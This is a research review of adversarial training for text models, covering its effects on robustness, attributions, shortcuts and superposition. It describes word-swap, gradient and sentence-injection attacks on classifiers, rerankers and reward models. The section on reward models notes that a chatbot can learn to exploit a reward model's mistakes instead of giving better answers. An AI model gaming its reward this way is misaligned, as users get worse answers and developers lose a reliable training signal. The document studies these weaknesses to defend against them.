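A shifted vector is hard to interpret. In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) looked up which word an ordinary perturbation pointed to most closely. For "practise", it was "UNFORTUNETELY". They therefore built perturbations only from directions to existing words. For each word in the text, the program finds the ten nearest words and computes a direction of length 1 towards each. The perturbation is a weighted sum of these directions, and the gradient determines the weights. A researcher can then read the perturbation as a move towards the word with the largest weight.

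In one positive review, the largest weight pointed from "better" to "worse", which would change the correct label if made as an edit to the text. In another case, the researchers made the suggested replacement in the text, changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie". The model's prediction switched from negative to positive, so the vector had led them to a genuine adversarial example.

Sato and colleagues expected the restriction to reduce accuracy, because it leaves the attack fewer options. The table shows the error rates in percent.

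| Data | No adversarial training | Any direction | Directions to words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 7.05 | 6.12 | 6.08 |
| Short film reviews | 17.36 | 15.84 | 14.24 |
| Product reviews | 6.24 | 5.94 | 5.58 |
| News topics | 12.01 | 10.93 | 10.07 |
| Wikipedia categories | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The restriction usually helped slightly. The biggest gain, on short film reviews, was about 17 of 1,066 test sentences. On a sixth task, finding grammatical errors, the two versions performed almost equally well.

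Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, object that these perturbations are harder to interpret than they seem. The weights can be negative, so a perturbation may combine moves towards some words with moves away from others. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4) again and a word has two neighbours, A in the direction (1, 0) and B in the direction (0.6, −0.8). The loss rises with slope 3 towards A and falls with slope 1.4 towards B. With a radius of 0.5, the weights are 0.45 for A and −0.21 for B, and the perturbation is about (0.33, 0.17). Describing it as a move "towards A" omits the move away from B, which produces the entire second component, 0.17.

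Barham and Feizi's version moves each word towards at most one neighbour and leaves 75% of the words in a text unchanged. They judged the perturbed reviews by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Perplexity was 117.9 for the original reviews, 123.9 with Sato and colleagues' perturbations, 122.5 with unrestricted ones and 119.0 with their own. Training with their version gave an accuracy of 93.54%, compared with 93.58% for both older methods and 92.69% without adversarial training. These accuracies don't support Barham and Feizi's interpretation that more realistic adversarial examples make better training material, since the most realistic perturbations did no better than the others. They do show that most of the changes in the older methods were unnecessary.

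Barham and Feizi also observe that the shifted vectors usually remain closer to the original word's vector than to any other word's. This helps explain why shifting "better" towards "worse" need not do the damage that replacing the word in the text would. The shifted vector is still mostly "better", so it is reasonable to train the model to keep the original label.

### Adversarial pretraining

These early experiments used small recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020), Liu, Cheng and colleagues applied virtual adversarial training to BERT and RoBERTa during both pretraining and fine-tuning. A penalty that ignores the label suits pretraining because the "correct" hidden word is often only one of several that would fit. The researchers found that this penalty worked better than ordinary adversarial training.

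Their method, ALUM, takes a single projected step, which makes each training step about 1.5 times as long. They pretrained one BERT model for a million ordinary steps and another for half a million ordinary steps, then half a million adversarial ones. To check whether the benefit came from extra computing time, they trained a third model for 1.6 million ordinary steps. On the inference dataset MNLI, the three models scored 84.5%, 85.8% and 85.0%, respectively. On ANLI, an inference dataset whose examples people wrote to fool models, they scored 47.4%, 50.1% and 47.8%. Extra computing time therefore explains only part of the gain.

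RoBERTa had already been trained on far more text, and further ordinary pretraining raised its larger version's MNLI score only from 90.2% to 90.3%. Adversarial pretraining raised it to 90.9%. The improvement on ANLI was much larger, from 49.7% to 57.0%, but the 49.7% comes from another team's experiment, so differences in fine-tuning may account for some of the gain. Liu and colleagues also report gains in question answering.

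### Does the training protect against other attacks?

More recent studies have tested whether a model trained on one kind of attack resists other kinds. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) trained a BERT spam filter on two attacks, one that inserts characters and one that uses invisible characters. Against unseen but related attacks, the filter came within 2.3 points of a version trained on the full range of attacks. It was much more vulnerable to a different kind of attack, which alters how the text is encoded. The Arabic models show a similar gap. Adversarial training helped them most against word substitutions and paraphrases, while changes to diacritics and to the look of letters remained effective.

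*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It covers three kinds of model that score text. A retriever finds passages for a search query, a reranker reorders the best of those passages by reading each one together with the query, and a reward model rates a chatbot's responses. In most of the tests, an attack succeeds if it lifts an irrelevant passage to first place or makes a response that people rejected score higher than the one they preferred.

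Three attacks each make up to 512 small edits, using simple changes to characters and words, HotFlip's gradient-guided swaps, or swaps that a masked language model proposes. A fourth, sentence injection, inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage or a preferred response, and succeeds if the score rises at all. To train against the simple edits, HotFlip swaps and injected sentences, the researchers add a penalty only when an altered text scores higher than the original. If the score rises from 1.0 to 1.5, for example, the penalty is 0.5² = 0.25.

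The table shows the results for rerankers. The first three columns of numbers give the average number of edits an attack needed, with failed attacks counted as 512, so higher is better. In the last column, lower is better.

| Trained on | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Sentence injection succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% |
| Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% |
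| HotFlip swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% |
| Shifted word vectors | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% |
| Injected text | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2% |
| Paraphrases | 114 | 55 | 88 | 21.1% |
| All except paraphrases | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3% |

Training on simple edits also protected the rerankers against both kinds of swap, although it needs no gradients to create examples. Training on shifted vectors carried over less well, especially to the masked-model swaps, which none of the models had trained on. None of these methods helped much against injected sentences, and training on injected text made the rerankers slightly easier to fool with edits. For the reward models, by contrast, training on injected text raised the number of simple edits needed to fool them from 98 to 163, while training on shifted vectors raised it to 148.

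Combining the methods gave the most even protection, but every model remained vulnerable. Masked-model swaps still succeeded against 92.4% of the passages with the combined reranker, compared with 93.8% before. The attacker is allowed many swaps, and a passage may no longer be irrelevant after a hundred of them, so some of these successes may not be errors. The number of edits is therefore more informative than the success rate.

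The combined training had little effect on ordinary performance. The rerankers' average score for ranking quality rose from 61.5 to 62.4, and the reward models' accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%.

A chatbot can act as an attacker against the reward model used to train it. Developers often train chatbots to produce responses that a reward model scores highly, and a chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of giving better answers. Tamber and colleagues trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary and adversarially trained reward models, then had Gemini 3 Flash compare the responses. With a moderate level of adversarial training, Gemini preferred the chatbot trained with the adversarially trained reward model in about 46% of comparisons and the other in 40% to 43%, depending on how strongly the training held the chatbot to its original behaviour.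 The rest were ties. The advantage is modest but statistically significant, and the preferred chatbot's behaviour also changed less during training.

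## Does adversarial training change which words a model relies on?

Adversarial training often changes which words a model relies on, but not reliably for the better. A model can become harder to fool without relying on better evidence. Researchers have studied this by comparing the words behind models' predictions with and without adversarial training. Many people expected more consistent improvement because of a theory from image recognition.

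### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks learn patterns that really do predict the answer but that a small change can reverse. They call anything a network can compute from an input a feature, f(x), and scale it to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

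E[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

meaning that its sign tends to match the label's. It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every input:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Suppose half of a set of reviews say "film" and the other half say "movie". Of the "film" reviews, 60% are positive, and of the "movie" reviews, 60% are negative. Let the label y be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and let the feature f(x) be +1 for "film" and −1 for "movie". The average of y · f(x) is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the feature is useful. But it is non-robust, because an attacker who is allowed to swap the two words can always choose the one associated with the wrong label, which lowers the average to −1.

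Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, robust or not. Adversarial training penalizes the use of fragile features, so a model trained that way should drop them and rely on the remaining ones.

The best evidence for the theory is an experiment with mislabelled pictures. Ilyas and colleagues changed each training picture imperceptibly so that an ordinary network classified it as a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. Almost every label looked wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of normal test pictures, on a ten-class dataset where guessing gives 10%. The imperceptible changes must have carried information that also holds for normal pictures.

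Ilyas and colleagues also argue that no explanation of a model can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the model relies on fragile features. If adversarial training stops the model from relying on those features, explanations should improve.

Not every adversarial example fits this account. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. Training that only fixes blind spots does not necessarily change what the model relies on. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are useful in the way natural ones are. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

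### What is fragile in a text?

One candidate is a word that happens to occur mostly with one label. In *Less Learn Shortcut*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) studied a Chinese dataset in which a model decides whether two questions mean the same. The word for "handy" occurs in 35 training examples, 33 of which have the label "same". Du and colleagues call a word biased if it occurs at least three times and at least 80% of its examples share a label. By this definition, 27% of the words are biased, and 41% of the examples contain one. This threshold is low, since with two equally common labels a word that occurs three times has a one-in-four chance of meeting it by luck. But the models did use these words, according to LIME. Biased words were among the four most important words about 80% of the time on two test sets and 68% on a third, far more often than randomly chosen words.

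In text, fragile features are not the same as spurious features, which predict the label without bearing on the task. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) contrasts genuine words such as "good" with spurious ones such as "Nolan", which a model might associate with praise. A synonym-swapping attack can replace "good" but not "Nolan", which has no synonym, so the genuine word is the fragile one under that attack. Hypothesis length is also spurious. Ravuru and Srivastava found that it is associated with the neutral label on MNLI, and one-for-one word swaps cannot change it.

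Which cues count as fragile therefore depends on the edits the attacker is allowed to make. Adversarial training should make a model rely less on the cues that the training attack can change, whether or not the developer wants to remove those cues.

### Comparing heatmaps before and after an attack

Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, provide the most direct measurements for text. They trained four kinds of network on four classification tasks, using adversarial examples from either TextFooler or PWWS. Then they attacked the test texts, computed integrated-gradients scores for the original and the altered version of each, and compared the two rankings of words with Kendall's rank correlation:

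τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

C is the number of word pairs that have the same order in both heatmaps, and D is the number that have opposite orders. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means half of the pairs have opposite orders.

The table shows some of the results under TextFooler, with and without ordinary adversarial training. The LSTM is a recurrent network, and the CNN is a convolutional network, which processes short runs of neighbouring words.

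| Network and data | After-attack accuracy (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, news topics (AG News) | 11.84 → 30.67 | 0.39 → 0.25 |
| BERT, long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.84 → 23.28 | 0.38 → 0.34 |
| LSTM, long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.16 → 29.18 | 0.53 → 0.60 |
| LSTM, types of question | 44.40 → 51.20 | 0.62 → 0.51 |
| CNN, short film reviews | 1.98 → 2.53 | 0.46 → 0.52 |

After adversarial training on AG News, BERT became much harder to fool, but its heatmaps became less stable. The share of word pairs that kept their order fell from about 70% to about 63%. The LSTM on IMDB became harder to fool, and its heatmaps became more stable.

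After-attack accuracy rose in all 32 combinations of network, task and attack. The correlation rose in 14, fell in 12 and stayed the same in six. For the older designs, the LSTM and the CNN, it rose in ten of 16 cases and fell in three, whereas for the newer ones, BERT and its later relative DeBERTa, it rose in four and fell in nine. The results with LIME were similar overall.

The two largest falls were for BERT on AG News and the LSTM on question types. These two models also had the largest drops in clean accuracy, both a little over three points, so perhaps the training damaged them more generally.

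### Right for different reasons

Chen and Ji argue that a robust model should give the same answer to an original text and its altered version, and for the same reason. In their example, a model classifies a review as positive because of the word "clever". It also classifies the altered review as positive, but because of "cinema". By the usual measure, the model has resisted the attack. But "cinema" doesn't indicate quality, so the model may misclassify a negative review that contains the word.

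In a similar real example from the paper, TextFooler changed "jacquot 's tosca is a treat" to "jacquot 's tosca is a cure". The adversarially trained LSTM classified both sentences as positive, but the most important word for its prediction was "treat" in the first and "is" in the second.

The example also exposes a weakness in the argument. "Cure" is a synonym of "treat" only in the medical sense, and a reader would not read it as the same praise. A model that stops relying on the word after such a swap may be behaving sensibly. *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) reports that most adversarial texts that fool pretrained models are unnatural and don't occur in practice.

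The averages in the table have two further problems. First, they cover all the test texts, including the many on which the attack succeeded. Even after adversarial training, TextFooler fooled BERT on well over half of the news items. When the prediction flips, the heatmap should change. Crothers and colleagues found that on film reviews altered by TextFooler, masking about 12% of the words was enough on average to change BERT's prediction, compared with 51% on the originals. So a flipped prediction tends to depend on a few words. To isolate models that are right for different reasons, one would have to average only over texts where both predictions are correct.

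Second, an attack usually has to change more words to fool a more robust model, and changing more words lowers the correlation by itself, as experiments by Sinha and colleagues showed. The attacks probably didn't alter the texts equally for the trained and untrained models. This could explain part of the fall in correlation for BERT, but not the cases where the correlation rose.

### FLAT: tying a word's score to its substitute's

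Chen and Ji's remedy is feature-level adversarial training (FLAT), which gives every word w in the vocabulary an importance score φ(w) between 0 and 1. During training, φ(w) is the probability that the word reaches the classifier instead of being masked. At test time, the program multiplies the word's vector by the score. A word has the same score in every context.

The loss adds a penalty to the prediction loss:

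L = L_pred + γ · Σ |φ(w) − φ(w′)|,

where the sum runs over each replaced word w and its substitute w′. If "fantastic" has a score of 0.9 and its substitute "marvelous" 0.3, the pair contributes 0.6. Training can reduce this by raising the score of "marvelous", so that both words get through.

The prediction loss L_pred is the usual loss on the unmasked words in both the original and altered texts, minus β times the entropy of the masks. Entropy is highest when a word is as likely to be masked as not, so most words' scores stay near 0.5, and only those of words with a clear effect on the loss move towards 1 or 0. Without the entropy term, nearly all scores drift to 1, leaving no meaningful differences between them to reduce.

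FLAT beat ordinary adversarial training on both after-attack accuracy and rank correlation in all 32 combinations. For BERT on AG News, it reached an after-attack accuracy of 32.29% and a rank correlation of 0.45. Clean accuracy was 94.07%, compared with 90.30% for ordinary adversarial training and 93.59% without adversarial training. The gains varied widely, even under the same attack. Under PWWS, the CNN's after-attack accuracy on AG News was 33.21% with ordinary adversarial training and 71.37% with FLAT, while BERT's on short film reviews was 14.44% and 14.61%.

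The ablation covers one case, the LSTM on short film reviews under TextFooler:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | After-attack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FLAT with both terms | 84.79 | 17.76 |
| Without the tie between scores (γ = 0) | 83.96 | 9.99 |
| Without the entropy term (β = 0) | 84.34 | 8.18 |
| With neither | 84.40 | 8.35 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 82.32 | 12.36 |

Neither term does much alone, and with either missing the model resists attacks less well than an ordinary adversarially trained one.

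Models trained with FLAT on TextFooler's examples also did better against six other attacks on short reviews. For example, BERT's accuracy under PWWS was 15.93% with FLAT and 13.01% with ordinary adversarial training. Two of the six attacks, BAE and CLARE, often make edits that leave human readers unable to tell the original sentiment, so better accuracy against them could be false robustness.

The improvement in rank correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the importance score φ multiplies the word's vector and so directly affects the attribution. Tying the scores of two words therefore tends to produce similar heatmaps by design. It also changes the model, since the scores control how much of each word's vector reaches the classifier, but they don't determine which label the word supports. Only the prediction loss prevents "bad" and "wicked" from having equal scores while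 supporting opposite labels.

### What a stable heatmap establishes

A model's attributions can be consistent even when it relies on the wrong words. Suppose a model labels reviews positive because they contain the word "film". If an attack replaces "clever" with "smart", the label may stay the same and "film" may rank highest in the attribution heatmaps before and after the change. This can still happen when a model is trained directly for stable attributions, as *DARE* (2023) aims to do for medical texts.

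An unstable heatmap is ambiguous too, since the attribution method may be at fault. If both predictions are correct, the substitute is good, and several attribution methods agree, a large shift is at most a reason to suspect that the model uses different evidence for the two texts. It does not show whether the model uses good evidence for either.

Researchers could answer this question more directly by running Ravuru and Srivastava's removal test on two models, one trained normally and one adversarially. If removing a suspected shortcut affects the adversarially trained model less, that model relies less on the shortcut.

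### How adversarial training can increase reliance on the wrong cue

In a similar test on images, adversarial training often made models rely more on a shortcut, the background. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, compared 20 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. In one test, they put objects on new backgrounds, taken from pictures of either the same class or a random one. Random backgrounds lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 9.7% relative to same-class backgrounds, and by 18.9% when the same design was trained against strong attacks. This gap was larger than in the ordinary counterpart for nine of the ten networks trained against changes of limited overall size, but for only five of the ten trained with a separate limit on each pixel.

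The mechanism is easiest to see in a model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. For an attacker with budget ε, Moayeri and colleagues show that the worst-case squared error is

( |error| + ε · ‖θ‖ )²,

where ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights in a way that depends on the attacker's limit. Take a core feature, which determines the answer, and a spurious one that always has the same value in the training data. Putting a weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the other gives correct predictions, and so do weights of ½ and ½. If the limit applies to the total length of the change, the attacker can shift the first model's output by ε but the second's only by ε · √(¼ + ¼) ≈ 0.71ε. Adversarial training therefore prefers the second model, although half of its output comes from the spurious feature. If the two features come apart in new data, that model fails.

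When the limit of ε applies to each feature separately, an attacker can shift either model's output by ε, so spreading the weight across features brings no advantage. A spurious feature can still make the model harder to attack if its values are on a larger scale. If they are ten times as large, a weight of 0.1 contributes the same amount to the output, and the attacker can shift the output by only 0.1ε.

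This contradicts Ilyas and colleagues less than it seems to. An image's background is a spurious feature but hard to alter with small changes, so adversarial training can remove fragile features while strengthening spurious ones.

The argument carries over to text most easily when training shifts the word vectors. The method of Miyato and colleagues sets a single limit on the size of the shift across the joined vectors of the whole text, so the output of a model that draws on many words is harder to change than that of a model that relies on a single word. However, the loss doesn't require the additional words to be relevant.

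With word swaps, the incentive depends on which cues the attack can change. Replacing "film" with "movie" is easy, so training on such swaps should make a model rely less on which of the two words appears. But a synonym attack leaves hypothesis length and most stop words unchanged, which encourages the model to rely on them. In text, the closest counterpart to an image's background is probably style. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) gives the example of beer reviews in which casual language goes with high ratings and formal language with low ones. Swapping one word for a synonym doesn't change the register of a whole review. The paper also reports that larger models are not reliably more robust to such shortcuts.

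This is a prediction, and the nearest recent evidence concerns a different task. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that earlier work found biases involving position, trigger words and domain in language models trained to resist attacks. It also notes that adversarial training can amplify shortcuts when the training examples cover too narrow a range.

### Evidence from text classifiers

Studies of classifiers have found mixed results. Yoo and Qi reported that their adversarial training improved BERT's explanations on tests that remove important words, but Crothers and colleagues found no consistent effect in a larger comparison. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) concludes that in domains other than images, robust features may not match the patterns people perceive, and that when they don't, adversarial training can make explanations less faithful.

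In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tried to filter out the fragile features instead. They put a narrow layer between BERT and the classifier and penalized the information that passes through it. On short film reviews, accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 25.3% to 37.6%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at about 93%.

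They also added up the importance of words whose sentiment matches the sentence's. On 200 attacked sentences, the total was 23.7% for their model and −3.6% for ordinary BERT. In one example, BERT gave weight to "perhaps" and "the", while their model gave weight to "joyless". However, their model classified 92.0% of the attacked sentences correctly, compared with 7.3% for BERT. Because importance here means support for the correct label, a model that gets more sentences right will tend to score higher regardless of which words it relies on.

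### Training with marked evidence

A more direct approach is to show the model which words matter. Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*, trained one network to classify a text and mark its rationale, the passage that supports the label. People had marked the rationales in part of the training data. The researchers then altered names, places and numbers outside the rationales and kept the labels the same. This teaches the model that those details don't affect the label, which a synonym attack can't do for a name like "Nolan". Such details had misled BERT, whose label for a review of a film about "The Saint" switched from positive to negative when names and a date were changed.

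Adversarial training with both these edits and shifted word vectors raised the overlap between extracted and human rationales from an F1 of 47.7 to 50.6 on film reviews, and from 54.7 to 57.3 on questions about passages. This is modest evidence that such training helps a model find the relevant text. But the classifier and the extractor are separate parts on top of a shared network, so a better rationale doesn't prove that the classifier used it.

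The rise in accuracy after the attack, from 3% for ordinary BERT to 38% for the adversarially trained model, is a safer measure of robustness than the fall in PWWS's success rate, from 96.67% to 26.92%. On the 100 test reviews, a 26.92% success rate is consistent with 38% accuracy after the attack only if the model classified 52 reviews correctly beforehand, which is hard to reconcile with its 94% accuracy on the full test set.

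*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, combines virtual adversarial training with a penalty that pulls the model's attention towards its integrated-gradients scores. It reports more faithful explanations on six datasets. Because the method also trains the model to agree with an explanation, the overall result doesn't show how much adversarial training contributed.

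Other results are less encouraging. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) examined models that first select part of a text and then predict from that part alone. On questions about passages, training on human rationales raised the score for selecting the right text from 15.8 to 36.1, but it also raised the score for selecting inserted, misleading text from 35.8 to 58.7. The models had apparently learned to select text that looks like evidence without learning to tell whether it answers the question. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) comes closest to a direct test. It uses an attack that changes the selected rationale without changing the prediction. Adversarial training aimed at predictions did not significantly improve resistance to this attack on film reviews or on questions about passages.

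### Edits that change the label

A model learns from adversarial examples which differences to ignore and from counterfactual examples which ones matter. Kaushik and colleagues found that classifiers trained on both original and rewritten reviews depended less on spurious words, such as mentions of a film's genre, than classifiers trained on either set alone.

In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) automated the rewriting of training texts. Their program identifies words that probably cause the label, replaces them with antonyms and reverses the label. The classifier trained with the rewritten texts put more weight on those words and less on others.

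Even training on counterfactual examples doesn't always help. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that, for natural language inference, these examples were no more useful than the same number of ordinary new ones and sometimes made models less robust on difficult test sets.

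## What changes inside an adversarially trained language model?

Adversarial training can change which words a language model's neurons respond to, how many features the model uses, and how many internal connections a task needs. The evidence comes from a few small language models, and much of the theory comes from toy networks and image classifiers.

### Neurons and parts of speech

In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared seven versions of BERT before examining the model's internals. They trained each version differently on short and long film reviews, then attacked it with four word-swapping methods, including TextFooler and BAE. Three versions were trained on word swaps. Two were trained on word vectors shifted by three projected gradient steps. One of these two used the correct label, and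 the other only penalized changes in the output, as virtual adversarial training does. The last two were trained on reworded reviews, such as back-translations, that were not chosen to fool the model.

The table compares ordinary BERT with four of the seven. Each cell gives the result after training on short reviews, then the result after training on long ones. The last column shows results on Yelp's reviews of businesses, a kind of text the models had not trained on.

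| Training | Successful attacks, average (%) | Accuracy on film reviews (%) | Accuracy on Yelp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0 / 63.8 | 85.27 / 93.49 | 87.06 / 91.24 |
| Word swaps (A2T) | 56.1 / 59.5 | 83.58 / 92.59 | 83.62 / 89.97 |
| Back-translation | 56.5 / 41.6 | 84.96 / 93.44 | 87.77 / 91.50 |
| Shifted vectors, with labels | 60.5 / 66.2 | 86.59 / 93.80 | 88.16 / 92.11 |
| Shifted vectors, without labels | 61.5 / 71.4 | 86.49 / 93.24 | 81.80 / 92.09 |

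All three versions trained on word swaps became harder to fool on average but lost accuracy on both film and Yelp reviews. Altinisik and colleagues suspect that some swaps changed the sentiment, so the models trained on some wrong labels. Yoo and Qi had found a slight gain in accuracy on long reviews with the same method.

Training on shifted vectors with labels raised accuracy in all four tests, although on short reviews the model classified only 14 more of 1,066 correctly. Also on short reviews, the success rate of attacks on the text fell from 33.8% to 20.9% for A2T but rose from 82.1% to 87.8% for TextFooler. A2T allows only close substitutes, so its edits may resemble the small shifts the model trained on more than TextFooler's do. On long reviews, training on shifted vectors took 158 minutes, compared with 1,600 for training on A2T's word swaps and 79 for ordinary training.

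The researchers then investigated why shifted vectors improve accuracy. Sentiment is a poor subject for studying single words, because the same word can occur in positive and negative reviews, so they trained new models with and without shifted vectors to label each word's part of speech. A neuron here is one entry in the list of numbers that a layer produces for each word. For each part of speech, they took the five neurons most closely linked to it, listed the words that activated those neurons most, and counted how many belonged to that part of speech.

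| Part of speech | Ordinary | Shifted vectors, without labels | Shifted vectors, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 2 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 6 of 10 |
| Comparative adjectives | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 13 |
| Modal verbs | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Past-tense verbs | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Colons and semicolons | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Third-person present verbs | 4 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 10 |
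| Adverbs | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Verbs ending in -ing | 10 of 12 | 14 of 18 | 15 of 15 |
| All eight | 33 of 71 | 40 of 76 | 48 of 73 |

The overall share of matching words was 46% in the ordinary model and 53% and 66% in the two adversarially trained models. Altinisik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes neurons more specialized. Past-tense verbs are an exception. The top words for this category included "restored" and "began" in the ordinary model, but in both adversarially trained models they included "expire", "become" and "exist", which are verbs in the wrong form.

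The researchers ran what they call an ablation study, keeping only the ten highest-ranked neurons and fitting a linear model to their values. The linear model scored 34.2% with neurons from the ordinary model, 38.6% with those from the model trained without labels, and 35.3% with those from the model trained with labels.

Altinisik and colleagues say that specialized neurons explain the better accuracy, but their results show at most that the two occur together. They measured accuracy on sentiment classification, but measured specialization in separate models trained to label parts of speech. The two measures of specialization also rank the kinds of training differently. Training without labels gave the best result in the ablation, yet it lowered sentiment accuracy on Yelp by five points for models trained on short reviews. The neuron analysis also left out the models trained on word swaps.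 Those models had lost accuracy, so the explanation would fail if their neurons had become just as specialized.

### Three features in two dimensions

Neurons may also be the wrong unit to study, since many respond to a mix of unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is something the network represents about its input, such as "this text is in French", and corresponds to a direction in the space of the layer's values. With two neurons, only two directions can be at right angles, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of them.

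*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that the best way to fit three equally important, rarely active features into two dimensions is to arrange their directions in an equilateral triangle, for example A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of the layer's values with that feature's direction. If only A is active, with strength 1, the values are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. The network can set negative readings to zero, which leaves the correct answer.

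If A and B are both active, the values are (0.5, 0.87), and each feature's reading is only 0.5 instead of 1. This error, caused by the overlap, is called interference. When features are rarely active together, interference is rare, and the network gains an extra feature with little loss of accuracy.

An attacker can make small overlaps between features inside the network add up to a large error, which rarely happens on ordinary inputs. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, and an attacker raises each of those by 0.05. Each one adds only 0.005 to the feature's reading, but together they add 0.5, although the feature itself has not changed. On ordinary inputs, most features are inactive, and positive and negative overlaps partly cancel out. The attacker chooses the direction of each change so that all the errors have the same sign. Tiny changes to many pixels are effective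 for the same reason.

Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed in their toy networks, but they were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks superposition explains. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Arora et al., 2026) adds that the formula for the attack doesn't by itself establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

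### Tests in toy networks and image models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. They trained 30 versions on data that varied in how often features were active, because rarer features lead to more superposition. The networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool. New networks trained adversarially stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair they compared closely, the robust network's features overlapped about half as much as the other network's.

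Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, provide stronger evidence, because they predicted the attacks themselves. Their toy network adds up the evidence for each of several classes and picks the largest total. To move the answer from class j to class k, the best change δ to the input is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where W is the matrix that compresses the input and w_j and w_k are the directions of the two classes. An attacker should change each part of the input according to how far its direction lines up with the difference between the two classes, even if it has nothing to do with either. The changes that projected gradient descent found had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, while random changes averaged zero.

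When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the directions no longer overlapped, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. An attack could then change the network's answer only by changing the input enough to change the correct answer too. Superposition also helps explain why an attack on one network can work on another. Attacks transferred 98% of the time when patterns in the data forced the networks to arrange their classes in the same way, and 5% of the time when the features occurred independently.

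Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. In one example, an attack that made a classifier mistake a truck for a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as the overlaps predicted. When the layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the predicted and actual effects on the other classes had a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to create vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

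Neither study tested language models, though these do have more to represent than they have dimensions. Llama 3 8B, for example, uses 4,096 numbers to choose among more than 128,000 tokens. But an attacker who edits text can't adjust a hundred features by chosen amounts, because replacing a word changes many features at once, by amounts that depend on the new word. The theory therefore applies more directly to embedding-space perturbations.

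### Which features does the training remove?

If overlap makes a network vulnerable, adversarial training could help by making the network store fewer features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) examined which features adversarial training removes, using the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, with 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. The faint features stand for non-robust features, the useful but fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. In all four settings, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 faint features. The network trained without adversarial examples kept all 100 features in two of those settings.

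The way Elimadi built the data makes this result almost inevitable. In the setting with the rarest features, about three strong features are active at a time, each with a value near 6. A typical input has a length of about 10, and the attacker may shift it by a tenth of that, or about 1. A faint feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attack can easily overwhelm it, and the network gains little by storing it. Elimadi also chose the settings from the range in which adversarially trained networks consistently drop more features. The study illustrates how adversarial training could remove fragile features, but the fragile features of real text, such as the choice between "film" and "movie", need not be faint.

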